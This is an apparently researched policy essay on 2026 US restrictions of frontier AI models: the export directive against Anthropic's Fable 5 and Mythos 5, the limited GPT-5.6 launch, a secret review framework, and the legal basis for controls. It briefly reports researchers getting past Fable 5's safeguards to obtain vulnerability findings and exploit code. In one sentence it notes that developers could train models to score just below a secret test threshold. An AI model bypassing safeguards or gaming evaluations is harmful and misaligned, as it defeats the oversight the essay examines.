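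Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) called the ideas far more ambitious than anything under serious consideration in Washington, and predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to protect its position. That suspicion is reasonable, because Anthropic can afford compliance more easily than a new competitor can, but it doesn't show that the tests are unnecessary.

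Somebody would also have to create the tests and train people to run them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a rival framework from OpenAI for leaving measurement methods, risk thresholds and testing organisations largely undeveloped. Anthropic's plan also depends on these. The MAX is a warning about private testers. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that the government must approve such testers and keep the power to act when they fail.

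If governments could agree on tests, certification would be a better response to general misuse than barring foreigners, because it would also cover domestic users. Amodei would let officials block releases only over the four named risks and would add protections against political favouritism. These limits would make it harder for officials to single out allied customers. Allies could also share the testing, and each country could still reject another's conclusion, as EASA did.

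Certification is much less useful to a government that wants to deny a model to a rival, since a safe and reliable model may be exactly what the rival wants. In aviation, the US uses both certification and export controls. The FAA certifies engines for safety, and GE still needs an export licence to sell them for the C919. Amodei also supports export controls on advanced chips.

Even if every government trusted the tests, allied customers could still be denied a model. In March 2019 other countries could keep the MAX out of their airspace, but nothing in the Chicago Convention lets a country force a manufacturer to sell it a plane. In June 2026, by contrast, Anthropic's foreign customers wanted a model that the US government wouldn't let them use. A certification agreement would protect such customers only if the United States also promised not to withhold certified models from its allies.

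## How has the United States restricted access to frontier models in 2026?

In June 2026 the US government intervened in the release of frontier models twice within two weeks. It ordered Anthropic to block all foreigners from using two models, and it asked OpenAI not to release another to the general public. The government had no certification system like the one Amodei proposed, and officials were still designing a voluntary scheme for reviewing models before release.

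### The executive order of 2 June

Trump had started his second term by revoking President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety. Hendrix (2026) points out in *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook* that this ended a plan for the Commerce Department to collect the results of developers' safety tests.

Officials became more cautious after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give the model to about 70 more organisations, partly because it doubted that the company had enough computing power to serve both them and the government. In early May, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The department already had similar agreements with Anthropic and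 OpenAI.

Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, suggested vetting new models "just like an FDA drug", according to Just Security. Trump planned to sign an executive order in May but withdrew the draft hours before the ceremony because of concerns that it would slow American companies competing with China.

He signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The order gave the NSA and other agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities, set the threshold for a "covered frontier model", and design the voluntary framework under which developers would give the government up to 30 days of early access. A developer could also ask whether an unfinished model would count as covered.

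Only cyber capabilities count towards the threshold, so a model that was unusually good at helping someone make a biological weapon but mediocre at hacking would not qualify. The order also tells agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate.

The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This limits only what officials can do under that section, and another clause leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact. The Commerce Department's power over exports comes from other laws, and the department used it ten days later.

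According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for Congress, the voluntary scheme could fall short if major developers stay out, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the danger.

### Why did Anthropic switch the models off for everyone?

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the Commerce Department sent a letter ordering the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The order did not affect Anthropic's other models. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026),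 calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

Under the directive, American citizens could legally have kept using both models, according to CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026). Anthropic turned the models off for them too because it couldn't reliably distinguish citizens from other users.

The difficulty began with using nationality as the test. Anthropic already blocked customers in certain countries, and it could estimate a user's location from an internet address. But neither a Chicago internet address nor a credit card from a Chicago bank shows whether the user is American or Canadian.

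Users' nationality was even harder to determine for business customers, because many of them build Claude into their own software. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warns that export controls could apply to any internal tool or automated agent that passes a foreign employee's work to the model. When a request arrives from a New York bank, Anthropic may not be able to tell whether an American or an Indian employee started it.

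Anthropic says the order took effect immediately. HSF Kramer (2026), another law firm, says the government gave the company 90 minutes, a figure that Anthropic's own posts don't include. Either way, Anthropic couldn't have collected and checked its users' passports that evening.

Even a good check would have let some foreigners through. If Anthropic had 100 million foreign users, for example, and wrongly cleared one in 10,000 of them, it would still have been serving 10,000 people in breach of the order. Turning the models off for everyone was the only quick way to be sure of complying.

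Reddie (2026) mentions in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose. The shutdown did make American customers notice the order, but the practical explanation seems sufficient for Fable 5. Mythos 5 is less clear-cut, because its few users were all at organisations Anthropic knew. Anthropic could have asked those organisations to exclude their foreign staff, but probably not within 90 minutes on a Friday evening.

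A future order might affect Americans less. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic later changed its privacy policy to say it may collect data on users' citizenship and nationality. If Anthropic builds a system to check them, it could block foreigners without cutting off Americans. That would make restrictions easier to impose, because fewer American voters and companies would complain.

### What prompted the directive?

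The letter gave no details of the security concern. The best-supported explanation is that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic confirms in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the government issued the directive after learning of their report. The Wall Street Journal, which Hendrix cites, reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with the White House. Reddie also says Jassy passed on the information, but may be relying on the same reporting.

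Anthropic disputes that the finding was serious. The Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. When Anthropic tested other models, several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration. On the evening of the order, Anthropic called the affair a misunderstanding and said that if the government treated every developer this way, new releases would essentially stop.

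If those tests are accurate, the directive did very little to keep the demonstrated ability from anyone. But Anthropic was testing its own product. Anthropic is also the source for the claim that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, found its safeguards extraordinarily strong.

The government had stronger grounds for concern than Anthropic's statements suggest. Anthropic had released Fable 5 only a week after writing that no developer it knew of had good enough safeguards for such a release, and Fable 5's safeguards were all that kept the public from using its Mythos-level hacking capabilities. Amazon was a credible source, since it was a Glasswing partner and sold access to Anthropic's models. Officials also couldn't tell from a few minor examples what else the technique might unlock. Anthropic spent the next two weeks examining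 the report with the government and trained a new classifier in response, which it probably wouldn't have done if the report had no merit.

Even so, a government that recalls a product used by millions should be able to explain why in writing. Anthropic said on 12 June that it had received only verbal evidence. The choice of whom to exclude was also odd. Hendrix reports that Dean Ball, a former Trump administration AI adviser, called the move "baffling" because the administration was relaxing controls on advanced chips for China while cutting off close allies who were using Mythos to find flaws in critical systems.

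A ban on foreigners would be easier to explain if officials feared that a China-linked group had gained access, or if they objected to Anthropic sharing Mythos with a South Korean telecoms company. Both explanations remain unconfirmed, and Anthropic mentions neither in its two posts about the order. Either could still be true, because the government may not have told Anthropic everything it knew.

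Some critics suspect that the government acted out of hostility to Anthropic, which had been fighting the Pentagon since February over limits on military use of its models. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* says it is hard to tell whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to crush a company they disliked. The timing makes the suspicion understandable but isn't direct evidence. Hostility to Anthropic can't explain the whole policy, because the government soon asked OpenAI, which had signed a contract with the Pentagon, to restrict a model as well. It might explain why Anthropic received an order after launching its model, while OpenAI received a request before launching its own.

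### Restoring access

On 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic that "certain trusted partners" could use Mythos 5 again. His letter, which Reddie quotes, ended the licence requirement for listed organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic describes the approved organisations as American, so a French engineer working for one of them could use Mythos 5 but the French government could not.

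Four days later the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them. Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July.

The new version of Fable 5 had a classifier that, by Anthropic's figures, blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocked a larger number of harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious ways around those safeguards, and computing power for official research. It describes these commitments as a mix of existing work and new proposals. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the department dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments.

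Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). The word "approve" is surprising because the administration had just denied creating a system of approvals. Noqta (2026), a Tunisian technology site, reports that Lutnick's letter allowed the government to bring back the controls if "circumstances change" or Anthropic broke its commitments. Noqta is the only source here for that detail, but the department could presumably have issued another letter anyway.

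Reports differ on what happened to Mythos 5. The Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper, wrote that Anthropic would begin restoring global access to both models. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that Mythos 5 was back for a set of American organisations, and that it was still working with the government to extend access to other partners at home and abroad. According to a note added the next day, access to both models "is now restored".

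The end of the licence requirement did not give everyone access to Mythos 5, and much of the confusion comes from assuming that it did. After 30 June, Anthropic no longer needed a licence to let a Japanese bank use the model. But Mythos 5 had never been on general sale, so the bank still needed Anthropic to admit it. Anthropic was consulting the government about whom to admit, so a foreign partner could still be waiting after the legal restriction had ended. The note of 1 July may mean only that users Anthropic had already cleared could log in again.

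Anthropic had commercial reasons to cooperate. Fortune (2026) points out that the company, which investors had valued at $965 billion in May, was preparing to go public, and that those investors would worry that the government could switch off its products at any time.

### The staged release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the same day that Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said that the company had planned to release the model to everyone but was limiting access at the government's request. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), an article from the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, reproduces his post and OpenAI's announcement.

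It's unclear how much say the government had over who was in the group. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that the government vetted the participants and that OpenAI was acting under pressure. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) also refers to "vetted partners". OpenAI's announcement says only that the company had told the government who was taking part. That would give the government less power than the right to reject participants, although OpenAI would probably have removed a name if officials had objected.

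OpenAI complied but objected to making this kind of limited release the norm. According to an Axios report cited by the Center for American Progress, the administration gave the company the go-ahead for a broad launch on 8 July, twelve days after the limited one.

Twelve days is much less than the 30 that the executive order allowed for government review. But the order envisaged officials examining a model before trusted partners received it, whereas partners were already using GPT-5.6 while the public waited. The administration was in effect running a staged release, although it hadn't finished writing the rules for such releases.

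The delay was also much less disruptive than the order to Anthropic, because customers hadn't yet built anything on GPT-5.6 and no one's software stopped working. A government that wants time to examine a model does far less damage by asking before the launch, if it knows of the danger by then. In Anthropic's case, the government had seen the model before release but acted on a report it received afterwards.

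### A framework that outsiders can't read

On Monday 3 August the White House said it had completed the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. It wouldn't say what the framework contained or who had seen it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). It also wouldn't say when companies would start using the framework, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026).

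Officials went over the framework with companies the next day. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among them. Three people familiar with the discussions told Axios that only participating companies would receive the details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026), which would exclude American allies.

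Some of the framework's contents leaked. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that companies can submit closed models for review under agreed security terms, and that the framework explicitly does not restrict open models after their release. It therefore gives reviewers no role when a Chinese company publishes the weights of a strong model. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly than of competition from Chinese AI models". Joseph Hoefer, an AI policy lobbyist, defended the omission, saying the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese open models, which the government could deal with separately.

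The government has good reasons to keep the benchmark secret. If the NSA published its tests, developers could train their models to score just below the threshold, and foreign governments could learn which kinds of attack worry American officials most. These reasons don't apply to the procedure, because the government could publish how long a review takes, who makes the decision and how a company can challenge it without disclosing the tests.

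An article in Tech Policy Press argues that reviewers also need a way to detect whether a model has been made more capable by further training after it passed review. Outsiders can't tell whether the American framework includes a way to do this.

Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the executive order.

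The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). In mid-October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026) listed matters that remained unclear, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing them with foreign governments.

### Did the government ask Google to restrict Gemini 4 Argon?

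Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, on 30 September but withheld it from the public, giving it first to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts. Arab News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* says Google was voluntarily giving the US government early access and mentions no government request to limit the release.

Google presents the restriction as its own safety measure. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists Fairwind, the programme that vets users, among the model's safeguards. Organisations in Fairwind can give only approved teams access to Argon and can't resell or share that access, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*. Google planned to offer the model later to paying API customers and to subscribers of its most expensive plan, but gave no date.

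| Model | What the government did | Who had access meanwhile | Wider release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Barred foreign nationals on 12 June | No customers | From 1 July |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Barred foreign nationals on 12 June | No customers until 26 June, then listed American organisations | Still limited after the controls ended |
| GPT-5.6 | Asked OpenAI to limit its launch | Trusted partners from 26 June | Go-ahead on 8 July |
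| Gemini 4 Argon | No reported request | Vetted cybersecurity organisations from 30 September | No date at launch |

Google might have restricted Argon to avoid the treatment Anthropic had received. It might equally have done so without any government pressure, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in April, before any executive order or directive. The release would have looked the same in either case, so it isn't evidence of how voluntary the American system is.

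### Is this licensing in all but name?

For 18 days in June, the United States had a licensing requirement, in the ordinary legal sense, for two models. Lutnick wrote on 26 June that a licence would "no longer be required" for the listed organisations, which means that Anthropic had needed one to serve them. Whether the export laws allow this is disputed, and an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog finds problems with the several possible legal bases it considers. It is harder to say whether developers who have received no such letter now need the government's permission too.

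Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, who wrote both its article and the October list of open questions, argues that they do. The administration sets the standard a model must meet, helps decide who gets early access, and tells the company when it can launch. Companies face no legal penalty for refusing, but every developer saw what happened to Anthropic. On this view, the Anthropic order meant that OpenAI's cooperation over GPT-5.6 was not fully voluntary.

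HSF Kramer similarly tells clients that the threat of sudden export controls makes it risky to stay out of the framework, even if it is nominally voluntary. Transformer calls the June directive the "worst version" of a licensing regime, because officials acted after the release and without an agreed threshold for what was too dangerous.

The executive order, however, expressly states that it does not create a licensing requirement, and the Congressional Research Service also describes it as stopping short of licensing. Just Security argues that the administration couldn't lawfully create a permit system unless a statute authorized it, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. Nobody has shown that OpenAI would have broken any law by launching GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. Companies also have reasons to accept a review, since government testers may find dangers they missed.

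The best test of whether the scheme is voluntary would be for a developer to refuse a request and launch anyway, which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI tried in June. The scheme would look voluntary if the government did nothing in response, but Conner would have a much stronger case if it sent an export-control letter the same evening.

I think he is right that the government's requests carried an implied threat after 12 June, but his claim that the administration is punishing companies for not complying with its requests fits the facts poorly. Anthropic had worked with the government on testing Fable 5's safeguards before the launch and still received an order three days after it. Cooperating may therefore not protect other developers.

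That makes the arrangement worse for developers in some ways than a formal licence would be. A licensed company normally knows what it had to show and how it could lose the licence, and it can often appeal. Anthropic had no comparable assurance when it launched Fable 5. A formal system would probably be slower, though, and OpenAI might have waited much longer than twelve days.

Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. Conner imagines officials accepting the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and refusing the Democratic National Committee. He offers no evidence that anything like this has happened, but if it did, the public would have no published criteria to check the decision against.

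The two sides are closer on what should replace the present arrangement. Conner wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict dangerous models, with public disclosure and court review. When Anthropic protested the June directive, it repeated Amodei's support for a power to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set by statute.

The administration has since publicly moved towards self-regulation. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord committing the companies to internal controls, outside audits and oversight by a board committee. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts this light approach with the review scheme Trump ordered in June. The accord doesn't settle the licensing question, because it covers only what companies must do. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on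 Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* welcomes the accord but criticises it for leaving companies unsure when the government can intervene, and with what tools.

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, which has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the group first met in the last week of October to discuss how existing laws could apply to AI. If the 120 days run from the announcement, its report is due around 1 February 2027.

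## Does US law let the government decide who may use a model?

No federal statute expressly lets the government decide who may use an AI model. The Commerce Department relied on export law when it barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. Congress wrote that law for goods, software and technical knowledge that pass from one person to another. Lawyers disagree about whether someone who uses a model on an American server receives any of these.

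### Items, exports and releases

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence to export "dual-use" products, which have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sets the details in the Export Administration Regulations. The regulations apply to "items", meaning physical goods (such as chips), software and technology (such as the knowledge needed to make chips). They mostly don't cover services, with a few exceptions such as helping a foreign military intelligence agency.

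Sending an item out of the United States is an export. Releasing technology or source code to a foreign national inside the country also counts, and lawyers call this a deemed export. If an engineer in Texas shows controlled chip designs to an Indian colleague on a work visa, the law treats this as an export to India. It would not be an export if the colleague had a green card, because permanent residents don't count as foreign nationals.

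A release normally requires the foreigner to learn something about the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay skeptical of the June directive's legal basis, cites a 2016 rule in which BIS said that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release. Potential access is not a release, because it reveals nothing.

### A letter to one company

When BIS changes its regulations, it publishes the new text and often invites comments. It can act much more quickly by sending one company an is-informed letter, a private notice that the company now needs a licence for a particular item or transaction. The requirement applies immediately.

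BIS has often used these letters to stop companies from selling chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, and public restrictions often followed, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The letter to Anthropic was unprecedented in breadth because it covered every foreign national in the world and a product that had needed no licence before.

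A company has good reason to obey such a letter before challenging it. Deliberately breaking the export rules can bring up to 20 years in prison. Congress also exempted BIS's export decisions from the ordinary federal law on public comment and court review, though a company can still argue in court that BIS exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution.

Joseph Hoefer, the lobbyist who later defended the White House framework's silence on open models, argues in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (2026) that each enforcement decision becomes a precedent, so officials can end up with a general system of control that nobody has debated or designed.

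### A prompt from Paris

If a woman in Paris sends a prompt to a model running on a server in Virginia and gets an answer, the June directive can lawfully apply to her only if something in that exchange is an export.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes model weights as the cleanest fit for export law, since they are the technology itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security could plausibly require a licence before Anthropic sent weights to a data centre in France or let a French employee work with them directly. But someone in Paris who uses the model remotely never receives the weights, so a control on them wouldn't affect her. It would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign researchers, including some whom the company might need to fix the problem that worried the government.

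The government could argue instead that using the model releases its technology, because customers can copy some of its abilities through distillation. Anthropic has complained that Chinese developers do this. Harvard Law Review answers with an analogy to ordinary software. Computers run object code, which programmers produce from source code. With effort, an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from the object code, yet giving object code to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation probably shouldn't turn a chat with a model into a release of its technology.

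The analogy fits less well for someone abroad, because emailing object code from Virginia to Paris is still an export. But the woman in Paris doesn't receive the model's object code either. She learns very little about the model from one answer, whereas a company that collects millions of answers may learn enough to train a competitor. The distillation argument would therefore support a limit on bulk use better than a ban on every foreign user.

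When a model answers a user in another country, the answer crosses the border, and Rozenshtein thinks it might count as the export. US export regulations define technology as information necessary for developing or using other controlled items, which include some hacking tools. An answer containing code that breaks into a hospital's network might therefore qualify, but a soup recipe wouldn't.

To justify blocking the recipe too, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't reliably separate the two kinds of request. Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether they could. Harvard Law Review adds that the letter named the two models but no type of answer, and didn't identify the controlled items that the answers might help someone develop. The answers also didn't exist yet, so the government may have been restricting only potential access to them.

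Export law has not traditionally covered foreigners' use of software that stays on American servers. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the law to remote use of controlled technology. That suggests many members thought existing law didn't cover such use, although legislators sometimes pass a bill just to remove doubt.

### Which power did the Commerce Department use?

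At first outsiders had to guess the legal basis, because neither the government nor Anthropic had published the letter. Just Security assumed that the department had used its power to require licences for exports that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction, as it had in earlier letters about chips. The letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, cited different provisions.

One was section 744.22 of the regulations, which applies to military intelligence users in a limited group of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. It fits poorly with an order that also covered civilians in countries outside that group, such as Norway. Harvard Law Review points out that the letter didn't explain what military intelligence agencies could do with Fable or Mythos.

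The other was 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), part of the 2018 Act, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. This is the government's better argument. The provision isn't limited to a few countries, and it lists informing a person that a licence is required as one way to impose an interim control. Frontier AI is also an obvious example of an emerging technology.

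However, the provision applies to technologies that the government has identified through a process involving several agencies and public comment. A challenger could ask whether officials had put Anthropic's models through that process. The provision authorises controls only on exports, so it also doesn't help the government unless using a hosted model counts as an export.

Rozenshtein concludes that the legal framework is at least plausible on its face, while Harvard Law Review finds it novel and uncertain. Rozenshtein shares some of that uncertainty, and thinks it is far from clear that remote use is an export. The government probably could have restricted the weights and might have been able to restrict particular answers, but its case for barring all foreign use is much weaker.

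Anthropic might also have claimed an exception for published software, because anyone could sign up for Fable 5. But the company had published only a way to use the model and had kept the model itself secret. That secrecy helps Anthropic argue that it released nothing, but makes it harder to argue that the software was already public. Mythos 5 fits the exception even less, because only selected organisations could use it.

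### Constitutional limits and emergency powers

The 1990s encryption cases concerned a programmer's right to publish code. A challenge to the June directive would more likely concern the right to send and receive a model's answers. The woman in Paris would be a poor plaintiff, because the Supreme Court has held that foreigners abroad have no rights under the US Constitution. A Canadian student in Chicago would have a better case, and so might Anthropic. The government would probably reply that it was restricting a dangerous capability, regardless of the ideas the answers expressed.

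The Constitution also bars the government from taking property without due process, which usually means notice and a chance to respond. In 2014 a federal appeals court ruled for Ralls, a Chinese-owned company that President Obama had ordered to give up wind farms near a Navy site in Oregon. The court held that officials should have shown Ralls their unclassified evidence and let it reply. Anthropic could have made a similar complaint about a letter that arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and didn't explain the danger. But Ralls owned the wind farms, and courts have long held that nobody has a vested right to trade with other countries.

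The President could also have tried to use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis for most American financial sanctions. After declaring an emergency over a foreign threat, he can block dealings in property in which foreigners have an interest. Sanctions on Russia already restrict some cloud-based services, so this law is easier to apply to services than export law is.

The emergency law has a different weakness. A provision called the Berman Amendment bars the President from using it to restrict "informational materials", and a model's answers arguably qualify. Legion Legaltech, a company that sued over the directive on 23 June, made this argument even though the letter had cited export law. The President would also need a suitable emergency. One candidate, discussed in the Harvard Law Review, is a 2019 order on communications technology, but that order was about foreign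 products coming into the United States. He could declare a new emergency, but that wouldn't remove the limit on informational materials.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, so the courts may never decide whether the directive was lawful. A future letter could raise the same questions.

### Renting chips from abroad

In November the department extended export controls to a different kind of remote use. Chinese companies can't buy the most advanced American chips without a licence. BIS confirmed in May that this requirement covers their subsidiaries anywhere in the world, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). But Chinese companies could rent time on chips in other countries' data centres. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia,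 Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as BIS tightened its controls on China.

The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a supplier to have a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the supplier knows the data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau, China or another country under an American arms embargo.

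The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of computing power. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip launched in 2022, scores about 15,800:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

A cluster of 760 chips is small by the standards of frontier AI. If each chip did 400 trillion useful calculations a second, the cluster would take just over a year to reach the 10²⁵ calculations in Amodei's proposed testing threshold. BIS adds together data centres that share work, so a company can't avoid the rule by spreading its chips across several connected buildings.

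The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a data centre may need a licence if it starts using its existing chips to serve restricted companies. Data centres already serving such companies above the threshold have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to get one. If a data centre won't say enough about its customers, the supplier must assume that a licence is required. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content, which could help Chinese shopping and social media companies.

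Exporters now also need a licence to send these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. BIS thinks that chips sent to these countries are especially likely to end up with prohibited users. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

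### Can export law cover a computing service?

BIS had previously advised cloud companies that its regulations did not cover renting out computing capacity. It reasoned that the provider was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the new rule as a significant exception to that guidance.

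BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed more authority. That bill hasn't become law, and WilmerHale doubts that the existing statute supports every part of the rule. There are also signs that officials disagreed. In its announcement, BIS (2026) attributed the rule to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which is unusual for an agency announcing its own regulation.

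The rule is still easier to defend than the June directive, because it mostly attaches the licence requirement to chips. If a data centre in Malaysia stops serving a local bank and rents the same chips to a Chinese AI developer, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer of the chips. Chips are clearly items under export law, which has long restricted what buyers may do with them. A court might object that the chips never moved, but it wouldn't have to treat a model's answer as an export.

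BIS also claims that renting these chips to Chinese companies was already illegal. A 2023 rule restricted sending chips to other countries "for an entity" based in China, and BIS now says the rule covered chips for rent. That would surprise many companies that had read the earlier guidance and thought they were complying. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the agency's statements about past deals contestable.

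### The end of the AI Diffusion Rule

The November rule also repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had published in January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration. That rule would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with easier terms for trusted countries. It also created the first export control specific to model weights, covering the unpublished weights of certain advanced models.

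In May 2025, the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced in a press release that it planned to rescind the rule and wouldn't enforce it in the meantime. The law firm Pillsbury notes that this left companies to decide for themselves how much risk to take. Although people often describe the announcement as a rescission, the control on weights was still formally in the regulations in June 2026, when Anthropic received its letter. The letter relied on other provisions.

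Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that the government no longer has a specific licensing rule for model weights. Weights are the part of a model that export law covers most clearly, and the government could still try to restrict them by sending another letter to a developer.

### Does the November rule cover using a model?

The rule doesn't affect the woman in Paris. France isn't a restricted country, and the rule covers chips sent to data centres abroad, while the chips that process her requests are in Virginia. The rule regulates who gets computing power and doesn't give BIS a general right to approve a model's users.

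The rule could affect some use of models indirectly. Suppose an American developer runs its model in a data centre in Singapore and sells access to Chinese companies. The data centre would be supplying computing power to those companies through the developer, and WilmerHale warns that suppliers need to look for this kind of arrangement. If enough of the data centre's capacity went to Chinese customers, its operator would need a licence. Anthropic and OpenAI already refuse to serve customers in China, so the rule probably matters less to them than to companies that rent out chips.

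The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027. Lawyers will probably ask BIS how to count computing power when thousands of customers share the same chips to use a model, because the answer could determine how far this indirect effect goes.

### A law for blocking releases

Congress could replace these arguments about exports with a law about AI models. Rozenshtein thinks it must pass such a law, with clear standards and a defined process, if the government is going to treat models as assets it can switch on and off.

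Two days before the June directive, Amodei published a plan for such a law. Like the FAA's rules for aircraft, it would have made tests mandatory and let the government block releases. He warned then that stricter measures might become necessary if AI became less like aircraft and more like nuclear material.

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation with further requirements. Companies would have to assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally, as well as before release. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, as bank examiners do in banks. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to help build its successors.

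The largest change from June is that the government could stop a company from training a model or using it internally. An agency would decide what safety and security measures a developer needed before its models reached a given level of capability. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calls this close to a "license to train" and notes that the agency could act even without an imminent danger.

Amodei asks for a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. But like the June plan, this process wouldn't protect foreign customers unless Congress also limited the Commerce Department's export powers.

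Congress would also have to decide whether to restrict abilities that are already available elsewhere. Hoefer distinguishes between testing whether a model adds to what an adversary could already do and testing only whether it has a dangerous ability. If Anthropic's comparisons with other models were accurate, the June directive would not be justified under the first test but might be under the second. The second test is easier to apply and catches dangers earlier, but it could eventually cover almost every frontier model.

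Other critics think Amodei's plan is too weak. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi supports mandatory testing but notes that the main developers already test their models, and doubts that tests and audits would have much force. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban "superintelligent" AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

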